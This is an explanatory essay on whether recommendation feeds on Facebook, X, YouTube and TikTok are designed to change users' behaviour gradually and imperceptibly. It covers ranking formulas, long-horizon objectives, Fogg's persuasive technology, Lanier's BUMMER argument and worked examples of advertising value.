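# Gradual, unnoticed behaviour change as the aim of engagement-maximising recommendation algorithms

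## How recommendation feeds work and what the claim about them says

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees, using predictions about that user. Amazon deployed the first widely known large one in the late 1990s to suggest products, and social media companies took up the idea in the 2010s, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Until then, most social feeds showed posts from followed accounts with the newest first, or close to it. Software now orders the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X largely by predicted engagement. Engagement is measured use of the platform, such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and return visits.

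Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for early work on virtual reality, says in *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary about social media, that the companies' product is "the gradual, slight, imperceptible change in your own behavior and perception" (transcript published by Scraps from the Loft, 2020). Stated as a claim that evidence could test, this means roughly that feeds change what users do and how they see things a little at a time, that users do not notice, and that producing this change is the purpose of the business.

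People who worked on the feeds disagree about that last part. Jeff Seibert, a former head of consumer product at Twitter, says in the same film, "Nobody, I deeply believe, ever intended any of these consequences." Facebook's *What ‘The Social Dilemma’ Gets Wrong* (2020) denies that the company's feed teams have an incentive to raise time spent, and cites a 2018 ranking change that cut use of the site by 50 million hours a day. By contrast, *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems* (2020) calls influence on behaviour the primary design goal of recommenders in many commercial settings. That is plainly true in a modest sense, since a shop recommends a kettle so that somebody will buy it. Lanier's claim goes much further, because it covers lasting changes in people who never notice them.

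Whether such a change is a goal or an accident affects what to expect and how to fix it. If a company is trying to change its users, better prediction should make the effect stronger, and users should change in whatever way the paying customer chose. If the change is an accident, it could go in any direction, the company may not know about it, and engineers might be able to remove it easily. In a middle case, nobody asks for the change, but training a system to raise a metric produces it, because users who have changed raise that metric. The company could then honestly deny wanting the change and still have a strong financial reason to leave it alone.

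*The Social Dilemma* blurs these cases. Its dramatised scenes show the algorithm as three men in a control room scheming to keep a teenager on his phone, but real recommendation algorithms are duller and easier to reason about. Santa Clara University's *The Social Dilemma Is a Half Missed Opportunity* criticises this portrayal.

### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

A platform has too many posts to examine each one closely every time a user opens the app, so it first gathers a shortlist using a fast and fairly crude method. On X, the shortlist holds about 1,700 posts, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which is based on code the company released in 2025. Some of these posts come from accounts the user follows, and X picks the rest from other accounts using models of users' interests and interactions.

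A slower and more accurate model then predicts how the user would respond to each post on the shortlist. According to the description X (2026) published with its May code release, the model estimates the probability of fifteen responses, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post and following its author, as well as muting, blocking and reporting. It uses the user's own history of such actions and, roughly speaking, predicts that the user will respond as similar people did to similar posts. Narayanan stresses that this step involves little psychology. Companies employ behavioural experts, but mostly to design the app, while the ranking models find patterns in behavioural data. The predictions are also not very good. On most platforms a user engages with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%, but Narayanan considers the predictions powerful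 in the aggregate.

The platform next has to turn many predictions into one number per post. The usual method is a weighted sum:

score = Σ wᵢ · P(responseᵢ)

Here P(responseᵢ) is a machine-learning model's estimate of the probability of one kind of response, such as a reply, and wᵢ is the weight the company chooses for that response. Σ denotes the sum of the products over all kinds of response. X gives negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports.

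*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) lists three of the weights the platform published in 2023: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. Suppose the shortlist contains a holiday photograph and a provocative question about politics, with the invented probabilities below. The photograph scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 1.0 × 0.05 + 13.5 × 0.005 = 0.2175. The question is much less likely to get a like but five times as likely to get a reply, so it scores higher, at 0.3675.

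| Post | P(like) | P(retweet) | P(reply) | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.2175 | 0.175 |
| Provocative question | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.3675 | 0.155 |

The last column uses a reply weight of 5.0, the value in the weights X published in August 2026, and keeps the other two weights at their 2023 values to isolate the effect. The photograph now comes first because the reply weight changed, while the user's tastes and the predictions stayed the same.

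Because the formula is a sum, many responses of one kind can make up for few of another. Li and Gao argue that this helps misinformation, which tends to attract quick reactions. They compared posts with equal total engagement from the 2024 US election and found that replies made up 33.0% of engagement with posts linking to low-credibility sites, against 46.4% for high-credibility sites. They then simulated the ranking system. Changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure and sometimes widened it, but holding a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotations did narrow it. The live platform may behave differently, but the simulation gives a fair idea of how a formula can favour material that no engineer chose to favour.

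After scoring, the system sorts the posts, lowers the rank of posts from repeated authors, filters out spam and violence, and mixes in advertisements. The platform records what the user does while scrolling. It uses those records to update the user's history, which informs the next predictions, and to retrain the model periodically.

This last step creates a feedback loop that could gradually change a user's behaviour. A user who watches one cycling video is shown more, watches some of them, and so provides further evidence of an interest in cycling. After a few months, the record reflects both what the user liked and what the feed offered, and the two are hard to separate. The order of posts also biases the data, since people pay more attention to those near the top. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) models the loop mathematically to look for unintended consequences.

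Outsiders can learn more about how these systems are structured than about how they behave. In X's 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running code depends on models, services, lists or settings that the company had left out. The parts that rank and filter posts were among the hardest to inspect. Published weights also go out of date quickly. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, platforms adjust them often, and Twitter had already updated its weights file once since releasing the code.

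### The next response or the long run

The weighted sum scores one post at one moment. Companies care about broader outcomes, such as revenue and whether people come back next month, but Narayanan explains that there is no good way to connect those outcomes to a single decision about what to show one user. Engagement gives feedback on every post, so it became the target. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) describes the result as systems tuned to users' immediate attentional impulses.

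An objective of this kind is short-sighted in a technical sense. Let rₜ be the reward from the t-th recommendation. The reward is whatever the system counts as success, such as a click, minutes watched, or the combined value of several responses. At each step, a short-sighted system picks the item with the highest expected rₜ, without considering later rewards.

The choice of reward still matters a great deal. Around 2012 YouTube switched from counting clicks to counting watch time. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, give two explanations: that watch time served viewers better because clicks rewarded misleading thumbnails, and that watch time converts directly into advertising. Both may well be right. Either way, a system that predicts how long someone will watch the next video still scores only that video.

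A long-horizon objective adds up the rewards over many steps:

maximise Σ γᵗrₜ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the objective is short-sighted again. When γ is near 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. The standard way to pursue such an objective is reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and feedback to choose actions that raise its total reward over time. YouTube's engineers have used it in recommendation.

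An invented example illustrates the difference. A user watches 10 minutes of cooking videos every day. If the feed offers a political talk show instead, the user watches only 6 minutes on the first day but develops a taste for it and watches 12 minutes every day after that. A short-sighted system compares 10 with 6 and keeps showing cooking. With γ = 0.9, a long-horizon system compares 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 with 6 + 0.9 × 12/(1 − 0.9) = 114 and switches to the talk show. The break-even point is γ = 2/3. Below it, the 2 extra minutes on each later day are discounted too heavily to make up for the 4 lost on the first day.

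The short-sighted system cannot make this trade because it does not count the later minutes when it compares recommendations. A long-horizon system can count the minutes gained later by changing the user, so it can come to favour recommendations *because* they change people, even if no engineer intended this.

This can happen only if the training data contain the delayed effect, γ is high enough, and users' behaviour can be changed. The sum also counts extra minutes the same way however they come about. It would reward introducing someone to a kind of music they come to love, or uncovering an interest they had all along, as readily as making them angrier.

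A short-sighted system is not necessarily harmless either. If repeated exposure makes people like things more, the loop of showing items, recording responses and retraining may move a user's tastes far from where they started. This could happen even though the system selects each item only for its immediate return and its objective does not reward the shift.

Companies can also account for long-term effects when they test new versions of a feed. They give a new version to a random group of users and compare that group with the rest. Most such tests are short, but Facebook ran at least one for a year, on notifications. Narayanan reports that sending more notifications raised engagement at first and lowered it over the year. If managers keep whichever version of a ranking system does best over a year, they may end up selecting one that changes users profitably, even though its ranking model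 predicts only the next response.

### What changes, and how the change arises

Behaviour, tastes and beliefs can each change without the others. Behaviour is what users do, such as how long they scroll, what they open and what they buy. Tastes are what they like or would choose. Researchers call a change in tastes caused by a recommender a preference shift. Beliefs are what users take to be true, and for most purposes include political attitudes. Someone who watches more cycling videos because the feed is full of them has changed their behaviour, and may stop when the feed changes. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, similarly distinguishes influence on what people do from influence on who they are.

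Platforms record behaviour in great detail, but the tastes they infer from it are unreliable. Narayanan gives the example of a TikTok user who lingers on an angry video and later regrets it; the log records only the time spent watching. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) examines whether Amazon's book recommender shapes preferences as well as learning them, by estimating how hard the system makes it for users to change their preferences. Beliefs are even harder to infer from the logs, so researchers generally have to ask people about them.

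Changes also differ in origin. Suppose a user comes to like angry political commentary more over a year of scrolling. If the platform or an advertiser wanted that and worked towards it, the change is intended. B.J. Fogg of Stanford included such intent when he defined persuasive technology as interactive technology made, distributed or adopted to change attitudes or behaviour. If nobody wanted the change, but the algorithm came to produce it because users who liked such commentary more raised its score, the change is learned. If the change followed from what the feed showed, but neither the designers nor the algorithm's objective rewarded it, it is a side effect.

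These three look identical to the user, so telling them apart takes evidence from inside the company or the software. A memo or a sales pitch could show that the company intended the change. Showing that the system learned to cause it takes both an objective that could reward the change and some sign that the system exploited that objective.

Facebook's 2018 ranking change had a result the company did not intend. The company wanted more posts from friends and family, so it scored posts on likes, comments and reshares, and gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. Posts that provoked outrage gained reach instead, and in 2020 Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5. This also makes the 50 million hours cited in the company's reply to the film somewhat weaker evidence, because Facebook gave up time on the site but adopted another measure of engagement. The episode documents an unwanted change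 in what the feed showed, but the ranking records alone do not show whether users changed as well.

### Gradual, and unnoticed

Lanier's phrase combines two claims that need different evidence. To show that a change is gradual, researchers need to measure the same people repeatedly. A single survey at the end of an experiment can show a difference between groups, but not whether it developed slowly or appeared in the first week. Behavioural data cannot show whether users noticed the change, so researchers also need to ask them, and preferably compare their answers with what they did.

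Behaviour change can be gradual or unnoticed without being both. A user may be aware, and annoyed, that an evening habit is growing from twenty minutes to two hours. A platform may change a ranking weight overnight and shift what millions of people read the next morning without anyone noticing. "Unnoticed" is also ambiguous, because a person might fail to notice that the feed has changed, that they have changed, or that the first change caused the second. Many people would admit to having become more irritable about politics without suspecting that the order of posts in their feed had contributed.

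Researchers usually measure the size of a "slight" change in standard deviations (s.d.). The standard deviation describes how much people differ on a scale, which allows comparison between studies that used different questionnaires. A small shift per person might still be worth a lot to a buyer who could obtain it across a whole population, so a small effect does not refute Lanier, though it does need to be distinguishable from zero.

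To judge whether an experiment, a product or a lawsuit supports the claim, a reader therefore needs to ask who, if anyone, wanted the change, how large it was, how long it lasted after the exposure stopped, and whether the people affected noticed it.

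## Persuasive technology at Stanford and the requirement of intent

Before social media existed, a small academic field already included the designer's intent in its definition. According to a 2010 profile in MIT Technology Review, B.J. Fogg named the field "captology", from "computers as persuasive technology", in 1993, when he was a graduate student in experimental psychology at Stanford. Fogg first had to show by experiment that computers could change behaviour at all. In one study, people were willing to do more work for a computer that flattered them.

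Fogg brought the idea to other researchers in 1997 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. The notice for the meeting, Fogg's *Captology* (1997), gives wholesome examples: a CD-ROM that entices children to eat fruit and vegetables, a handheld organiser that helps students spend wisely, and a web agent that encourages a retired couple to keep working on their home page. The meeting's agenda already included ethics. Fogg published a paper setting out definitions in 1998 and a textbook in 2003. In between, Fogg set up the Stanford Persuasive Technology Lab, whose students went on to work at Facebook, Google and Instagram.

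### Where a machine gets its intent

Fogg (1998), in *Persuasive Computers*, defined persuasion as "an attempt to shape, reinforce, or change behaviors, feelings, or thoughts" about something. The word "attempt" makes intent a requirement. A rainstorm may cause people to buy umbrellas, but it does not persuade them, because nobody intended that effect. Fogg added that if an umbrella manufacturer could somehow cause rain, the storm might qualify as a persuasive tactic.

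In Fogg's view, computers have no intentions, so any intent to persuade must come from the people who create, distribute or adopt the software. Fogg called the intent endogenous when it comes from the makers, as with a video game designed to teach children good health habits. It is exogenous when one person gives the technology to another, like a mother who buys her son an electronic organiser hoping he will become more organised. It is autogenous when people use the technology to change themselves, as a dieter does with a calorie counter. One product can involve several kinds of intent. Fogg also warned that people often see intent where there is none and miss it where it exists.

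Fogg's 2003 textbook *Persuasive Technology* keeps the requirement of intent under the heading "Persuasion Is Based on Intentions, Not Outcomes". A health game designed to change children's habits is therefore persuasive technology even if it fails, while a product that changes the habits of millions by accident is not.

### From the three roles of a computer to autoplay

Fogg thought computers could persuade as tools, media and social actors. A tool makes a behaviour easier or supplies useful information. A heart-rate monitor, for example, sounds an alarm when the wearer's pulse leaves a chosen range. A medium provides an experience. At a San Francisco museum, for instance, visitors made hypothetical choices about sex and saw how those choices affected their chances of contracting HIV. A social actor, such as a cartoon character that praised children for eating vegetables, behaves somewhat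 like a person. A social media feed works mostly as a tool and a medium. Much of the praise users receive there comes from real people, whose likes the platform counts and displays.

The textbook also distinguishes macrosuasion from microsuasion. Macrosuasion is the overall persuasive purpose of a product, as with a computerised doll that needs constant care and is meant to put teenagers off early parenthood. Microsuasion is a smaller persuasive element in a product with another main purpose. A social network's reminders and notifications are microsuasion if the network exists to connect friends, but the whole product is macrosuasion if Lanier is right that the business sells behaviour change.

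Fogg later gave designers a simpler model, which UI Patterns' *Understand user behavior* summarises. In it, a behaviour happens only when motivation, ability and a prompt coincide. Ability largely means how easy the action is. Motivation and ability can make up for each other, since people will do difficult things they badly want to do and easy things they hardly care about. The prompt, which Fogg originally called a trigger, is whatever sets off the action. A Facebook birthday reminder is a good prompt because it reaches someone who is mildly willing to send a greeting and can do so in seconds.

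Autoplay, which starts another video when one ends, clearly fits these design principles, whether or not its inventors had read Fogg. Without it, a viewer who wants to keep watching has to choose a video and click. Autoplay removes that effort without changing the viewer's motivation, and it starts the next video while the viewer is still looking at the screen. It also makes stopping harder. The end of a video used to be a natural prompt to do something else, but now the viewer has to interrupt the next one.

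Tristan Harris, a former student of Fogg's who became a design ethicist at Google, describes the competitive pressure behind features such as autoplay in KQED's *Tech Insiders Call Out Facebook for Literally Manipulating Your Brain* (2017). In his hypothetical example, autoplay raises time on YouTube by 5%, so Facebook loses traffic and has to make its own videos play automatically.

The behaviour model explains a single action at a single moment, so it explains autoplay much better than the slow change Lanier describes. Someone may watch an extra half-hour every evening because of autoplay and stop the day the platform removes it. Fogg did think repetition was important. He told MIT Technology Review that people check Facebook to feel that they matter, and that "eventually it becomes a ritual." But a habit of checking Facebook is different from a change in what someone likes or believes.

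### Which changes in a feed's users count as persuasion

Engineers who choose watch time as a target, and keep the versions of a feed that raise it, intend people to watch more. In Fogg's terms their intent is endogenous, and the feed is persuasive technology in that respect. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, admitted in 2017 that the creators of social platforms had consciously exploited a vulnerability in human psychology, in a remark replayed in WNYC Studios' *A History of Persuasion*.

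Good motives do not alter this. In *Making Technology Less Manipulative*, Harris (2017) said he founded his start-up, Apture, to help people learn things while reading online, but sold it to publishers such as *The Economist* as a way to keep readers on their sites for longer. He found it very hard to admit the difference between these aims while a dozen employees depended on him.

*Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology* (Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander, 1999) distinguishes intent from motive. In its example, three people each persuade a stranger to eat more fruit and vegetables. One cares about the stranger's health, another wants income for the family farm, and the third hopes the stranger will get a bad piece and fall ill. All three have the same intent but different motives. Harris's motive was learning, and his intent included more time on the site. Much of the industry's talk about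 connecting the world also concerns motives, and it can be sincere without showing that nobody meant to change how much people use the product.

A drift in political views, by contrast, may not be persuasion in Fogg's sense. If a feed makes its users angrier about politics and nobody at the company or paying it intended that, the effect is like the rainstorm's, however large it is. An advertiser or campaign that used the same feed to make people angrier would be persuading them.

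An algorithm may learn to cause the drift because angrier users watch more. Under Fogg's definition, this drift is not persuasion at first, because the engineers asked only for watch time and the software has no intentions. But if an umbrella maker discovered that smoke from its factory was causing rain, and kept the chimneys running because sales were good, the rain would become a tactic. A company that learned what its algorithm was doing and kept it for the extra viewing would be in much the same position, since Fogg's condition covers those who distribute a technology as well as those who build it. It is harder to classify a company that knows of the drift, dislikes it, and keeps the algorithm for other reasons, a situation for which courts have their own tests of intent.

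James Williams, who spent more than ten years at Google, thinks the condition is poorly defined. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Freedom and Persuasion in the Attention Economy* (2017), he objects that practically all design involves some intention. The egg holder in a refrigerator door steers people more narrowly than the shelf does, but it would be odd to call it more persuasive. He also objects that researchers in the field focus on designers and overlook the companies and investors above them. A company may want people to use its app more often so that it can raise venture capital or find a buyer. The app's designers may be unaware of that aim, or even oppose it, and the finished product will still reflect it.

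The complaint about designers is a little unfair to the 1998 paper, which also counts distributors' intent, but Fogg did tell researchers to concentrate on endogenous intent. According to Williams, the field then mostly studied academic projects and avoided the commercial products that persuade people every day. He proposes counting anyone whose intentions shape the product as a designer. On that reading, a feed is meant to raise watch time even if no individual engineer cares about it. Political drift still falls outside the definition of persuasive technology if none of these people wanted it.

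### The ethical tests the field set itself

Fogg left side effects out of the definition but still took them into account. He asked anyone building persuasive products to avoid deception, respect privacy and enhance personal freedom. He also compared what each party stood to gain and lose. When a computerised slot machine uses animation to make gambling more compelling, for example, the manufacturer and the casino gain, while players lose money and time. He thought researchers should act as watchdogs by identifying persuasive techniques, measuring both the intended effects and the side effects, publishing their findings, and taking or calling for action if a product proves harmful.

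Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander went further and wrote eight principles. The best known is a golden rule, that designers should never try to persuade people of something they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves. Another principle holds creators responsible for "all reasonably predictable outcomes" of a product's use. The two writers illustrate it with the stranger and the fruit. If the stranger dies of a rare allergy to kumquats, the persuader is not to blame, but if the allergy is common, the persuader should have thought of it. They apply the same reasoning to designers:

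| Outcome | If it is ethical | If it is unethical |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Praiseworthy | Responsible and at fault |
| Unintended but reasonably predictable | Not responsible | Responsible and at fault |
| Unintended and not reasonably predictable | Not responsible | Not responsible |

Political drift caused by a feed belongs in one of the two lower rows. A company can therefore be at fault for changing people's politics even if it never tried to. Whether it is at fault depends on how much it could have foreseen, which changes as evidence comes in. In 2018 Facebook might reasonably have failed to predict that a heavy weight on reshares would favour outrage. Once a company has data showing such an effect, it can predict what will happen if it leaves the weight in place.

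The effects of a system that learns from data are harder to predict than those of a talking doll. *Ethical Reflections on Persuasive Technology* (2024) argues that the uncertainty of data-driven algorithms, and the number of parties responsible for them, make the older assessments difficult to apply. This is fair, but the uncertainty is also a reason for companies to test for long-term effects, because otherwise a company could limit its blame by measuring less.

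The disclosure principle has a larger gap. It requires creators to reveal their motives, methods and intended outcomes, except where this "would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal". Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander allowed the exception because people who know that a product is trying to persuade them may resist it. Almost any company could claim this exception, since few think their goals are unethical. The principle also covers only the outcomes that creators intend. A platform could announce that it orders posts to increase viewing, and publish every ranking weight, without telling users that their tastes were changing, because its own staff had not noticed.

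### Did the lab train the industry?

Critics later treated the lab as a source of the industry's methods. The Lowdown Blog (2018), in a copy of a *Wired* article by Simone Stolzoff, describes it as a toll booth for designers on their way to Facebook and Google. Instagram's founders worked on projects there alongside Harris, who says that one of them, Mike Krieger, was his project partner and built Instagram using many of the techniques they had learned. Ed Baker, later head of growth at Facebook and then Uber, attended lectures there. The psychologist Richard Freed (2018) makes the harshest charge, that Fogg groomed students who used his methods to build technologies that now consume children's lives. Freed also quotes a boast on Fogg's own website that Instagram had influenced more than 800 million people and that its co-founder was a former student.

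In the lab's most famous course, in 2007, teams of students built apps for Facebook, which had just opened its platform to outside developers. One team's app, which let users send friends points for "hotness", reached 5 million users and made a million dollars from advertising, according to WNYC Studios. About 500 people, including investors, came to the final presentations.

Fogg rejects the charge. "I haven't taught people how to keep people on devices," he told the programme, and he compared himself to a climate researcher blamed for climate change. In a statement he signed for the Stanford Persuasive Technology Lab, he says that the lab taught ethics from its earliest days, and that in 2006 it made a video warning the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about persuasive technology. The video covered the political use of "persuasion profiles", which record what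 kinds of appeal work on a particular person.

Fogg's record is more mixed than that reply suggests. The 2003 textbook has a section on conditioning (shaping behaviour with rewards) that covers periodic rewards in computer games. Its ethics chapter lists conditioning among the methods that "raise red flags". mediaX's *Persuasion Through Mobile Devices and Operant Conditioning via Interactive Technology* describes the lab's work on how rewarding different digital stimuli are, though the related phone projects encouraged people to drink water and sleep better. By 2010 Fogg was consulting for Nike and American Express, running boot camps at $1,599 a head, and declining to discuss particular campaigns on the record. Client confidentiality is normal for a consultant, but it is hard to reconcile with a watchdog's duty to publish.

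Harris does not hold Fogg responsible. He told WNYC Studios that persuasive technology existed as a discipline before Fogg named it, that the course included a segment on ethics, and that several classmates later founded highly manipulative companies anyway. Harris's final class that term discussed what would happen if someone had a perfect profile of a person's mind and could use it to persuade them of anything.

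The list of alumni shows that future designers passed through the lab, but it doesn't establish that their products would have been different without it. Companies that test thousands of variations on their users can discover that autoplay works without the lab's help. The lab's methods also apply mainly to buttons, reminders and rewards. The ranking models that choose which posts a feed shows involve little psychology, so Fogg could have strongly influenced notifications while having little effect on ranking. The lab has since become the Stanford Behavior Design Lab and moved away from persuasive technology. Around 2019, Fogg taught a course on reducing screen time after a morning when neither of his parents, both in their eighties, looked up from their screens to greet him.

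## Jaron Lanier's argument that behaviour change is the product

Fogg looked for the intent to persuade in the people who make, distribute or adopt a technology, while Lanier looks for it in the company's revenue. Lanier argues that a social media company survives only because outside parties pay it to change how users behave, even if its engineers mean well and its algorithms understand nothing. He developed this position over several years, and the early version was more about money than manipulation.

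### From unpaid data to changed behaviour

*Who Owns the Future?* (2013) argues that digital networks make a few companies rich while the wider economy shrinks. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary, Lanier's remedy is for companies to pay people for the data they supply. His favourite example is translation software, which needs a constant supply of new phrases from bilingual people and threatens their jobs. This relates to behaviour change because companies that give users free services in return for their data have to find their income elsewhere.

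By the time of *Ten Arguments for Deleting Your Social Media Accounts Right Now* (2018), Lanier was mostly concerned with what the paying customers get. He calls the companies "behavior modification empires", though he also says that people in Silicon Valley are mostly decent. He told The Jordan Harbinger Show, a podcast, that advertising has on the whole helped people learn about new products. He objects to advertising when it shapes the material around it. An advertisement on a podcast interrupts a conversation that would have happened anyway, whereas he thinks a feed assembles short items to make the advertisement work better.

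In *The Social Dilemma*, Justin Rosenstein, a co-inventor of Facebook's like button, says that users' attention is the product. Lanier then calls this "a little too simplistic" and says that the gradual change in users is the only thing the companies have to sell.

### BUMMER and the Skinner box

Lanier's name for the business model is BUMMER, short for "Behavior of Users Modified, and Made into an Empire for Rent". Raley (2019), in *Delete Your Accounts*, a review of the book, lists its six parts under Lanier's own labels:

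| Lanier's label | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| A: "Attention Acquisition leading to Asshole supremacy" | Attention is the reward, so the most obnoxious people tend to dominate |
| B: "Butting into everyone's lives" | Constant collection of data about users |
| C: "Cramming content down people's throats" | Algorithms choose what each person sees |
| D: "Directing people's behaviors in the sneakiest way possible" | The system measures responses and adjusts the feed to alter behaviour |
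| E: "Earning money from letting the worst assholes secretly screw with everyone else" | Third parties pay for influence over users |
| F: "Fake mobs and Faker society" | Bots and false accounts create an appearance of popular opinion |

Most of these can exist without the others. A newspaper can fund itself with advertising without watching its readers, and a subscription video service can watch its viewers closely without having advertisers. Lanier objects to the combination, and his argument depends mainly on D and E, a system that can alter behaviour and customers who will pay for that. He thinks that, among the largest companies, only Facebook and Google rely on this combination, because Apple, Microsoft and Amazon have other sources of profit. Raley finds the boundary imprecise and suggests that the list describes Amazon fairly well. The complaint is reasonable, especially now that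 Amazon sells tens of billions of dollars of advertising a year.

Lanier explains part D using the work of B.F. Skinner, the American psychologist who studied how rewards shape behaviour. In a Skinner box, a caged animal gets food when it does something specific, such as pressing a lever, and so does it more often. Skinner called this operant conditioning. Lanier adds that symbols can replace real rewards, a lesson from Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs came to salivate at a bell they had heard at feeding time. A like can work as a treat, and insults or silence as electric shocks. Macmillan's *You Are Losing Your Free Will*, an extract from the opening of the book, states that behaviourist methods can train people who do not know it is happening, which is the claim most relevant to the word "imperceptible".

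Operant conditioning strengthens whatever action came just before a reward, so it explains some of what happens on social media much better than the rest. Users get likes after posting and new material after pulling on the screen to refresh it, so they may well learn to post and refresh more. But they get no such reward for buying hair wax or warming to a candidate. An advertiser who puts a brand next to pleasant pictures is doing something closer to Pavlov's pairing of bell and food, and one who announces a sale is mostly informing people.

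Lanier calls behaviour modification a statistical effect, more or less predictable over a population but impossible to establish for one person. He imagines an algorithm discovering that people with certain tastes in food dislike a candidate more when the candidate's picture has a pink border instead of a blue one. The algorithm could use this without anyone knowing why it works.

### The argument in four steps

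Lanier writes as a polemicist and does not number his premises, but the core of the argument seems to be this:

1. Users pay little or nothing, so third parties provide the revenue.
2. Those third parties pay only for a change in what users do.
3. Attention that changes nothing is therefore worthless to them.
4. So the change is the product, and attention is only a means of producing it.

"Change" has to mean a difference from what would have happened otherwise. A soft-drink company that advertises to loyal customers wants them to carry on as before, and pays because some of them might drift away. The quantity it cares about is

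Δ = P(action with the ads) − P(action without the ads)

where P is the probability that a user takes the action the advertiser wants.

The first step is sound for Facebook, which got about 98% of its revenue from advertising in 2020. The second is nearly right, but advertisers pay for a change they expect, and they can be wrong. Lanier sometimes overlooks this. He told The Jordan Harbinger Show that Facebook would be bankrupt if it were not changing people's behaviour. That doesn't follow, because people can keep paying for something that doesn't work, as patients did with bloodletting for centuries. He was more cautious in a 2018 interview, Simon's *Delete Your Account*, where he conceded that the manipulation is sometimes "oversold" to the people paying for it.

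Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is weaker than the line in the film. The same four steps apply to a free newspaper or a commercial television channel, whose advertisers also want sales. The steps also don't require the change to be gradual, slight, unnoticed or lasting. Someone who sees an advertisement for a nearby dentist and books an appointment has changed their behaviour immediately and knowingly, and their tastes are the same as before. Lanier mentions the local dentist as an example of the early, harmless kind of online advertising.

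Lanier responds to the comparison with older media by pointing out that a television or print advertisement was fleeting and identical for everyone, and that nobody monitored the audience all day to adjust the next one. This difference is a reason to suspect that feeds are better at changing people, but only measurements of behaviour can show whether they are.

### What one percent would be worth

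Lanier says that the product is a slight change, then imagines a company offering to "change the world one percent in the direction you want it to change" for $10 million (transcript from Scraps from the Loft). This is why he expects the effect to be small for each person but still valuable to a buyer. He does not specify one percent of what, and the answer makes a large difference.

An advertiser's gain, before paying for the ads, is N × Δ × v, where N is the number of people who see them, Δ is the change in the share who act, and v is the profit from each extra action. Suppose a $10 million campaign reaches 100 million people, 2% of whom would have bought the product anyway, and each sale earns $20. If "one percent" means one percentage point, the share of buyers rises from 2% to 3%, and the million extra sales earn $20 million, twice the price of the campaign. If it means one percent more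 sales, the share rises only to 2.02%, and the 20,000 extra sales earn $400,000, leaving the advertiser with a $9.6 million loss. To break even, the campaign has to raise the share by half a percentage point, which means 25% more sales.

In the profitable case, 99 people in 100 still do what they would have done without the ads, assuming the ads put nobody off. The remaining person buys the product, but neither she nor the seller can tell whether she is one of the extra million buyers or one of the two million who would have bought it anyway. A change could therefore be imperceptible and still be worth millions. It would not need to be gradual, and it would be slight only on average, because most people would not have changed at all.

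A close election can make a small change worth even more. Suppose a candidate is about to lose a state by 2,515,000 votes to 2,485,000. If 1% of the opponent's voters switch, the candidate gains 25,150 votes and wins by 20,300, because each switch moves the margin by two votes. In a state where the candidate is ten points behind, the same change would be worth nothing to a buyer who only wants to win.

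### The change advertisers buy and the change the feed causes

The behaviour change that Facebook sells to advertisers may differ from the change that its feed produces. Advertisers pay for purchases, donations and votes, but the feed ranks posts by predicted engagement, using a formula that weights likes and replies.

*The Social Dilemma* contains some evidence of this separation. In the film, Harris says that technology companies have distinct goals for engagement, growth and advertising, with algorithms serving each. Tim Kendall, once Facebook's director of monetisation, recalls colleagues talking about dials that Mark Zuckerberg could turn to get more users in Korea or slightly more advertising.

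On Facebook, advertisements compete in an auction separate from the recommendation system. Roughly, the auction multiplies each advertiser's bid by the estimated probability that the user will take the action the advertiser wants, then adds a term for quality. More scrolling creates more places for ads, and records of what people do improve the predictions of both systems. The company therefore has a commercial reason to want users to scroll more, and the advertiser wants them to buy something, but nobody has asked for other changes in them, such as a shorter temper or a new obsession with cycling.

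Lanier mostly accepts this distinction when he speaks at greater length. In Next Big Idea Club's *The Father of Virtual Reality*, an interview about the book, he describes an engine that adjusts what people see so that they will eventually buy something different. Citing Facebook's own research on emotion, he calls the crankiness, paranoia and sadness a "side effect". On this account, the only intended change is in what people buy. Advertisers did not ask for the darker mood, which worries Lanier most.

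Lanier told Simon how the darkening might happen. The algorithms search blindly for whatever raises engagement. Fear, anger and jealousy rise quickly and subside slowly, so a system that measures people from moment to moment will pick them up more readily than trust or affection. A lasting bad temper could be either a side effect or a learned change, and Lanier does not try to separate the two.

Lanier also argues, on The Jordan Harbinger Show, that programmers tell themselves they are fitting the feed to the user when they may be changing the user to suit the feed, and that there is no way to tell which is happening. He is largely right about the ordinary records of a running system, but an experiment can separate the two. Researchers can give a random group a different feed for some months, then offer everyone the same choices and see whether the groups choose differently.

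Lanier compares gradual behaviour change to compound interest. He argues that each adjustment is trivial, but together they eventually produce families and electorates that distrust one another. Whether the changes add up this way depends on how fast they fade. If each week of exposure moves a person by one unit and the change is permanent, the total after a year is 52 units. If half of the accumulated change disappears every week, the total never exceeds 2. For the effect to compound, each change would also have to make the next one larger. That could happen if angrier people chose angrier material, but the metaphor is no evidence that it does.

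### Zuboff's version, in which the product is prediction

Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard Business School, gives a slightly different account of the product in the same film, saying that the companies sell certainty. Her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) describes firms that collect more behavioural data than their services need, turn it into predictions, and sell the predictions in what she calls behavioural futures markets. In the film she compares these markets to those in pork bellies or oil.

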